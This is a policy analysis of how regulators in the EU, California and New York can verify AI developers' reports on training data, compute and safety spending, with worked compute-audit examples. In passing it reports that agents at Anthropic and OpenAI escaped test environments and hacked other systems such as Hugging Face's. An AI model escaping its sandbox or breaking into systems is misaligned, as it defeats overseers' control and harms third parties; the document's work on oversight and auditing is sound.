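TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that models are now so advanced that assessing them requires great expertise and enough time. The Commission takes advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, which can ask the Commission to request information from a developer and can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

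These are advantages over an emergency-management agency that receives summaries. But the panel's 60 members are advisers rather than auditors. Somebody still has to read each developer's answers, notice what is missing and write back, and the size of the panel is a poor guide to how many people do that.

None of these authorities depends on AI developers the way the US Federal Election Commission depends on politicians, so their conflicts of interest are less direct. Virkkunen also told TVN24 that the most important thing is to speed up the creation of European models, so an American developer that the Commission fines could accuse it of helping European rivals. California's Office of Emergency Services is part of the governor's administration, though the attorney general, who decides whether to sue, is elected separately. The White House answers to the president, who can change his mind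 about a voluntary accord.

| | EU | California | New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can it demand records?** | Yes, from the provider | Summaries and incident reports; more only through a lawsuit | Summaries and incident reports | No, commitments are voluntary |
| **Who can test the claims technically?** | The AI Office, with outside experts | Nobody under SB 53 | Nobody under the RAISE Act | Auditors hired by the companies |
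| **Is it independent?** | Of developers, but the Commission also promotes European AI | Of developers, but one agency answers to the governor | Of developers, but part of the state government | No, it answers to the president |
| **Can it find developers who never filed?** | It can designate a model nobody notified, if it learns of it | No register of developers | A register of developers, but not of their internal models | No, only companies that joined |

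### Developers and models nobody has reported

An authority cannot request documents from a developer it doesn't know about. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because officials need information to begin oversight but can compel developers to provide it only after oversight has begun. Their clearest example is the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials request code, data and the model itself, but officials would already have to know which companies to investigate.

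Customers, researchers and journalists can examine a model that a company releases, but not one that it uses only internally. The internal model may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than the public version. SB 53 covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that it does not define key terms such as "extensively". A developer can therefore decide in good faith that it has nothing to report.

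New York's register gives officials a list to check reports against. But like the US register of lobbyists, it omits anyone who never registered, and it lists developers rather than models.

The Commission can declare that a model poses systemic risk even if nobody has notified the Commission, but it first has to know about the model. To help it find out about models, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These companies know only about models they can use, so the whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of the three for internal models.

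Only a few companies train the largest models, and most are well known. An undisclosed model therefore seems more likely to come from a known developer than from an unknown one. Similarly, Iraq carried out undeclared nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a known research centre.

### Training-data summaries as an early test

The summaries of training data are the first evidence of how developers respond to one of these laws. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers had to publish them from 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce this duty during the first year.

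In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026 that they had found five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed and one, for Microsoft's Phi model, failed. They found none for the main models of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Small research teams had written theirs, so difficulty was a poor excuse for not publishing one. Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that the large companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

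The number grew quickly after that. On 7 August, five days after the enforcement powers began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries, including some from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. By early December the figure was 80, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

The duty had stayed the same since August 2025, but the possibility of a fine had changed. This is fairly good evidence that the threat of enforcement led developers to publish, although some may just have needed time to prepare.

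The Commission also began asking for missing summaries. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first use of the new powers in late August 2026, a few weeks after well-publicised security incidents at several AI companies. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, including Chinese firms among the recipients. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the copyright and training data questions, but that may be the total for both sets. In early August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December there were also summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

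The number of missing summaries also rose, from 20 in August to 46 in December. As a share of all the summaries the lab had found or expected, that was an increase from 34% (20 of 59) to 37% (46 of 126). These shares only approximate the rate of non-compliance, because the lab calls its list preliminary and some of the models may be variants that another summary covers. The 80 summaries it found also include some for old models that did not need one until 2027. Still, the list of missing summaries includes 14 models from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI, all companies that evidently know about the duty.

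The summaries that do exist are often vague. The lab grades them for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. In December every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, while both summaries from the French company Pleias got an A+. In August the lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. Developers are supposed to list the websites they have crawled in the official template, but none had.

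These grades come from a careful but formal check. The lab compares each document with the template and the law, without access to the training data, so a developer could get an A+ for a detailed account that was false. The search for missing summaries reveals more because it starts from the models on the market. The lab also compared some summaries with lawsuits. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments, but the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about the websites the company had collected data from.

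A substantive audit of the summaries would be difficult without the developers' help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can absorb a text without reproducing it, so failing to extract a book from a model doesn't prove that the developer left the book out. Researchers can sometimes test whether a model has seen a particular document, but they have to know which document to try. Nobody can tell by questioning a model whether the people whose data it contains consented. Shen and colleagues expect that data suppliers, workers or consumers who know a summary is wrong may have to push for it to be checked.

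EU enforcement seems likely to concern safety next. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now let outsiders examine some of what the companies would otherwise report on alone. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

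Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for a government regulator and the bank can't make them leave, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope matters because an assessor whose agreement covers only a model's behaviour would have no reason to see the records of how much compute was used to train it.

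An earlier inquiry at OpenAI was tightly limited. After the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

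How much access an assessor needs depends partly on whether the developer might be lying. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In their simulation, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the classifier's output for a different input. The auditor used a detection program to decide which answers were genuine. The researchers varied how much of the classifier's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large the detection program was.

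Access to the internal workings was decisive for catching these substitutions. In a separate task, where the auditor only had to estimate whether a classifier treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power mattered more. An assessor may therefore need only limited access to measure an honest developer's model, but more to check whether the developer is honest. The classifiers were tiny compared with commercial models, so the experiment supports this general point more strongly than it supports requiring any specific level of access.

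*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more non-public material and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, the best existing practice had reached only the first level. METR's later access at Anthropic seems closer to the second, though that depends on which records its staff may open. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, among other things, how a company divides its computing power. Several of these researchers work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have experience of auditing but also an interest in more of it.

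Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another concern, for the reasons seen in Gujarat's pollution audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Auditors can be under pressure even when fees are not involved. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Italian auditors who hoped the mayor would reappoint them were in much the same position.

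### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's general approach. Ziosi wrote the report with 12 others, led by Scott Singer, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It argues that lawmakers face a dilemma over evidence. AI is changing so quickly that detailed rules written now may fix ineffective requirements in law, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose these, and public bodies verify what the companies say.

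A good argument for collecting self-reports is that California learns more from a published framework than from none, and that the framework commits the company to one account, as a campaign return does.

Critics object that SB 53 relies far more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion about verification. Ziosi and her co-authors partly concede the point, saying that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They disagree with the critics mostly about whether the law is a sensible first step. They are probably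 right that it is, but it is not enough on its own.

Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when they have tested enough. Better auditing alone would not solve this problem, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework even if the framework requires very little. Campaign finance has no real equivalent, because Dana Holt could not set her own spending limit. Martino Lena would require developers to disclose their choices in a standard public format, without telling them what to choose. That would make companies easier to compare, but somebody would still have to check that a company did what it disclosed.

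Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before moving. The moves don't make its argument wrong, but they show how small the pool of experts is and why rules on moving between auditors and developers matter.

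Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but auditors must register with the state, keep their reports for at least ten years and refuse work where a financial interest would impair their objectivity. They also may not use staff who were responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. The original deadline for registration was January 2029, but Newsom ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

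Newsom's order also asked experts to consider whether the state should require verification of the frameworks and risk assessments that developers file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). That would bring the present filing system closer to a substantive audit. In November his expert panel proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. It also proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be the only people outside a company aware of an undisclosed model.

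These are recommendations, and legislators cannot introduce bills based on them until they return on 7 December. One would add a self-reported figure for how much computing power a developer uses to automate AI development. To verify the figure, an auditor would need to see how the developer divides its chips among different jobs.

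## Checking a reported training-compute figure

Developers calculate training compute either from the model or from the hardware. Both calculations are short multiplications that a regulator can repeat in a minute. It is much harder to determine whether the developer used the right numbers and counted everything it should have.

### Two ways to calculate it

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns by predicting text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives a simple formula:

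Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, counts only the active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, an auditor who counted all of them would overstate its training compute tenfold.

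The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but the effect is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step, so utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers, and is roughly twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so an auditor who assumes the wrong number format can get a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

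The two methods give similar results when developers disclose all the inputs, but the results can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of them. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design or the size of its training data. But they would make developers report figures from both methods.

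### A declared figure of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, just below the 10^26 threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The regulator learns that the developer used 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers.

- Time: 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds.
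- Compute at full speed: 35,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 = 2.69 × 10^26 FLOP.

The answer then depends on utilisation:

| Utilisation | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.8 |
| 40% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 |

The declared figure implies a utilisation of 0.9 ÷ 2.69, or 33%, which is quite ordinary. If utilisation had been above 37%, the run would have crossed 10^26. Chip counts alone therefore cannot refute the declaration. They could only cast doubt on a much lower figure, such as 0.3 × 10^26, which would imply 11% utilisation.

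The implied utilisation also depends on the number format. If the developer had trained the model with 8-bit numbers, the chips' peak speed would have been about twice as high, and the same declaration would imply a utilisation of only 17%, which is low enough to need an explanation.

An auditor with access to the developer's systems can go further by checking the speed of training. Suppose the developer says the model has 300 billion active parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens. The model-based formula gives 6 × 300 billion × 50 trillion = 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the declaration. To process 50 trillion tokens in 90 days, the chips must have averaged about 6.4 million tokens per second.

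The auditor can compare that speed with the training logs, then ask the developer to run the same code on the same chips for an hour. If the chips process nine million tokens per second, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the reported figure is lower, the developer may have improved its software since the original run or paused that run for two weeks. Routine breakdowns are a weaker explanation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

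### What the developer has to count

The calculation covers one training run, but developing a model usually involves more than that. The European Commission tells developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a broader count. They would include all the compute the developer used on the project, with a few exemptions, because they expect developers to shift work into exempt activities.

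The two approaches differ on failed runs. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. The Commission lets them leave out experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned from them, while Casper and colleagues would count discarded versions as part of producing the final one. Erben's team agrees with the Commission, comparing such experiments to earlier research that every developer builds on.

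Both approaches count the compute a developer uses to generate its own synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model produced. Under the Commission's rules this includes rejected material, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. The developer may leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, partly because nobody can reliably tell such data apart from other public data.

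In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate another, called the teacher. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues include it, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. DeepSeek had improved V3 by distillation from R1, another of its models, but did not report R1's costs. Casper and colleagues would exempt a teacher that someone else released openly, since its training costs are often unknown and anyone can use it. They suggest that regulators might still count a resource that the developer itself released within the previous six months or so.

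Both approaches count later training, such as fine-tuning, when the same developer does it. Under the Commission's guidelines, it still counts after the model's release. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, another company that does the training normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a customer added 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the extra compute would probably not appear in either company's figure.

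Safety work is another point of disagreement. Casper and colleagues exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count doesn't discourage it. The Commission exempts safety tests but counts safety training, because the training changes the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues warn that safety training can also make a model more capable. The Commission's rule is easier to audit, because nobody has to judge why the developer did the training.

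Here is how the choice of rules could affect the developer in the example:

| Work | Compute (10^26 FLOP) | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 90-day run | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Abandoned earlier run | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Training the teacher | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **1.76** | **1.06** | **1.76** |

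The declared 0.9 × 10^26 is accurate for the main run but incomplete under either set of rules. (California's law has its own definition, so neither total settles whether SB 53 applies.)

The broader total better measures the compute used to produce the model, but it is harder to calculate. If a research project helped with five models, someone has to decide how much of its compute to assign to each, and the researchers accept that such grey areas are inevitable. Their proposed itemised report, with a justification for each estimate and exemption, would be valuable under either approach because regulators could calculate both totals and see what the developer had left out.

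### The Commission's 30% tolerance

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must also document their assumptions. For a reported figure of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the tolerance covers 0.63 to 1.17 × 10^26.

Some tolerance is necessary because developers often estimate compute before training starts, but it creates a difficulty near the EU's threshold of 10^25. A developer that honestly expects to use 0.9 × 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission, even though the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25 and still fall within the tolerance. The developer must still monitor its use in case the total turns out higher.

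The example also shows how a tolerance can hide an omission. The complete total under the Commission's rules is 1.06 × 10^26, which is within 30% of the declared figure, so a regulator that compared only the totals might overlook the missing synthetic data and fine-tuning. But a developer that knowingly leaves out part of the computation isn't giving its best judgement. The regulator should therefore check what the developer counted before it assesses the error in the total.

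### Formal, accuracy and completeness checks

A formal check of an EU notification would confirm that it arrived within two weeks, gives the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, and explains how the compute was estimated. An official can also repeat the multiplication, and the example would pass all of these checks.

A notification may also be only a forecast. Developers plan their use of chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run begins, and to notify it at that point if they expect to cross the threshold. Someone has to check later how much compute the developer actually used. Erben and colleagues recommend further reports when training ends and when the model is final.

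An accuracy test would trace each number in the calculation to a record: the chips to a delivery note or cloud contract, the dates and utilisation to job logs, and the tokens to the training data. It would also compare the model-based and hardware-based totals. The same study suggests treating a gap of more than tenfold between them as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is very lenient, since a developer could declare 0.9 × 10^26 by one method and 8 × 10^26 by the other without exceeding it. Honest estimates seldom differ by more than a factor of two, so a larger gap is a good reason to ask for the underlying records.

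The developer supplies the inputs to both methods, so their agreement shows only that the developer's account is consistent, as Dana Holt's return was. Erben's team acknowledges that comparing the two methods would not detect fraudulent reporting.

A completeness test would start from all the chips the developer could use, not from the declared run. Suppose outside records show that it had 100,000 chips for a year, or 36.5 million chip-days. The declared run used 35,000 chips for 90 days, or 3.15 million chip-days, about 9% of the total. The other 91% may have gone to serving customers or running small experiments, but the auditor has to check that none of it was used for an undeclared stage of training or another large model.

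Even that would miss chips the auditor didn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the search for undeclared work into accounting for all the activity in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. Nuclear inspectors had to learn to do both after Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered.

### Who holds the outside records

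Four kinds of record would help an auditor most:

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage data | Cloud company | Which chips the developer rented, and for how long | How efficiently it used them |
| Chip deliveries | Chipmakers and server suppliers | How many chips a buyer received | What the chips did |
| Power use | Electricity supplier or data-centre operator | When the chips were busy | Which job they were doing |
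| Job logs | Developer, and sometimes the cloud company | Which job ran on which chips, and how fast | Whether the log is genuine |

Power readings are a useful check on the number of chips. If each chip in the example drew 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 35,000 chips running for 90 days would use about 98 gigawatt-hours. A reading of 30 gigawatt-hours would show that something was wrong. But chips also draw power while they wait for data, so power use would probably be too similar at 33% and 40% utilisation to tell the two apart, and that is the difference that matters here.

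Job logs are the most informative of the four, but they are very large and mostly under the developer's control. Erben and colleagues say that some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and they suggest letting developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip. An auditor who accepts averages should still ask for the full logs for a few randomly chosen days.

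In the EU, the Commission can already get job logs and copies of cloud bills from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Act also requires technical documentation that includes the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. In California, the attorney general would probably have to sue to get the same records.

Getting the records directly from a cloud company is harder. Article 91 does not cover cloud companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need a new law and probably the help of other governments. Until then, the Commission could ask developers to voluntarily have their cloud company send it the records directly, and a refusal would be a reason to look more closely. This arrangement would be less useful where the developer and the cloud company are the same business, as at Google, because the bill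 would be another internal document.

Chip deliveries have the same problem, since most chip sellers are also outside the EU. Erben's team suggests requiring sellers to disclose large sales, which would let regulators list the owners of the biggest clusters. Similarly, a US order on AI, since revoked, briefly required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 101,000 H100s. The 35,000 chips in the example would have been well below that threshold.

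### Anthropic's figure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some data on the company's model training in a post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the 10^26 FLOP figure includes training after the main run.

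One of the replies in that thread shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who had tried to work out the size of Anthropic's models from evidence such as prices, had guessed that the company initially trained its Claude Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Kaplan's post he revised his assumptions:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
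| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

The totals come from applying the model-based formula to his two sets of assumptions. Neither set is absurd, yet one total is four times the other, and they fall on opposite sides of 10^26. An outside estimate like this gives a regulator reason to ask for records, but it is weak evidence of whether a developer lied or told the truth.

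Kaplan's statement also shows that an accurate compute figure may fail to identify a capable model. He attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more from the same compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, can also greatly improve a model without changing how well the original model predicts text.

He illustrated this with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before such refinement. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026)) but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

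These comparisons use loss rather than compute, and the two companies measured loss on different data. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed using pretraining metrics to set shared limits on AI development. A compute threshold has a similar weakness, because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and outside assessors working inside the companies.

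### Whether 10^25 is the right threshold

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They expected 10^25 to cover too many models, perhaps hundreds by 2026, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the authorities to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against raising the threshold to 10^26. The EU would then not have presumed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models posed systemic risk, even though some were among the most capable available. The Commission could still have designated them individually, and Erben's team relies on this power to deal with capable models below the threshold. But the Commission would have to assess each model first, whereas above the threshold the developer has to show that its model is not among the most advanced.

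Better algorithms could eventually make even a threshold of 10^25 too high. Lowering it further would bring in many harmless models, and nobody has a clear scientific basis for choosing either number. Some critics conclude that compute is the wrong measure. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it before training, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

A staff shortage is a weak reason to raise the threshold, because a regulator can receive many notifications and audit only some of them. The cost to developers is a better reason, since crossing the threshold also brings the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The EU could keep notification at 10^25 and reserve the expensive duties for the most capable models, but it would have to change the rules.

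Casper and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for development cost, so that a project would be covered if it crossed either the compute or the cost threshold. This would cover a developer that spent heavily on human-written data and little on compute. It would help much less with algorithms that make training more efficient, since those reduce both compute and cost.

### Technical verification

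Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, studied how countries might check each other's large AI projects under a treaty. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and described six methods:

| Method | How it could help | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false figures or hidden training | Ready to use |
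| Interviews with staff | Accounts that conflict reveal a problem | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for undeclared work or data centres | Has precedents, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they did | Some features are common, but reliable verification needs research |
| Devices on the network | Traffic between chips should match the declared job | Needs research and new equipment |
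| Power meters and other sensors | Total activity should match the declared jobs | Needs research and new equipment |

The three methods that depend on people were largely available, though nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme fails if everyone who knows about a false figure stays loyal. The technical methods could eventually be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expected that a determined country could get around them until researchers made substantial progress. Unsolved problems included proving from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and predicting how much power a given job should use.

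A national regulator needs less than this. Treaty inspectors may face a government that helps hide the work, whereas the Commission can demand a company's logs and fine it for a false answer. The law also protects employees in the EU from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing, so the main obstacle to using it is legal. Rerunning a short stretch of training is probably practical today with a cooperative developer, but making the test resistant to deliberate deception is still a research problem.

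Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating compute from a model's test results and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Given Kaplan's statement, this looks like a poor test of honesty, because better algorithms can produce the same results as under-reported compute. It could still help a regulator choose which developers to audit.

Inspectors who can see inside a data centre might leak or steal a model, and Baker and colleagues recommend restricting checks to very large clusters and using methods that keep the developer's data confidential. Checking a compute figure is less intrusive than many other audits, because an auditor can confirm the number of chips, the hours and the processing speed without reading the training data or copying the model.

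## Checking how AI developers say they divide compute and money

An auditor can check how much computing power a developer used against outside records, such as cloud and electricity bills, but few outside records show compute allocation, which is how the developer divided that power among uses such as training, serving customers and safety work. A cloud company's invoice for 10,000 chips looks the same whether the developer used them to make a model better at programming or to test whether it lies.

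A developer can therefore report the right total and still mislead people by how it categorizes the parts. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That description is fair for total compute, but much less so for the share that goes to safety.

### An invented research budget

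Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research in a year. Some of the work clearly concerns safety, most of it clearly doesn't, and two large items serve both safety and other purposes.

| Work | Spending ($ million) | Narrow count | Middle count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting deception by models | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Testing new models before release | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
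| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Making models more capable | 8,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **300** | **800** | **1,500** |
| **Safety share** | | **3%** | **8%** | **15%** |

A reasonable person could defend any of the three counts. Tests before release show both whether a model is dangerous and whether it is good enough to sell. Training a model to follow instructions helps it refuse to design a weapon and also makes it a useful assistant. An auditor who traced every dollar to an invoice would find no error in any of the counts.

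Dana Holt did something similar when she moved €2,000 of hall hire out of her campaign spending by labelling it as a cost of ordinary party meetings. The auditor could test her claim against a legal definition of campaign spending. No law defines safety spending, so a developer whose reported safety share rose from 3% last year to 15% this year may have changed only its definition. To rule that out, a reader needs a list of the mixed-purpose work and last year's figure recalculated under the new definition.

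The share also depends on whether the developer counts money or compute. Suppose the $10 billion consists of $8 billion for compute and $2 billion for staff, and the deception researchers use $160 million of compute and $140 million of salaries. They account for 2% of the compute, 7% of the staff costs and 3% of the total spending.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it allocates compute. The clearest news account, Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the dates as 13 to 20 July. Safety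 work here includes alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

Other journalists soon misstated what these figures covered. A Bloomberg story by Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, put the share at "6 to 12% of its computing resources" and described the work as safety monitoring. Scripps News did the same. But Anthropic's 6% was a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research took half of the company's compute, the safety work would be 3% of the total. Monitoring, which means watching what models do while they run, is also narrower than safety research.

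A month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gave the 12% another meaning, the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. Soni and Infobae both describe it as a safety share, so EconoTimes probably misread it. Checking such a claim should start with writing down what the developer counted, what it divided by and which dates the figure covers.

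Anthropic called its figures conservative because it classed compute that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability compute. Since a company has an interest in looking safe, undercounting safety is better than overcounting it. But the rule applies only to even splits, and someone still has to judge which splits are even. In the invented budget, staff who considered the instruction training an even split would report 8% for safety, while staff who judged it slightly more useful for safety would report 15%.

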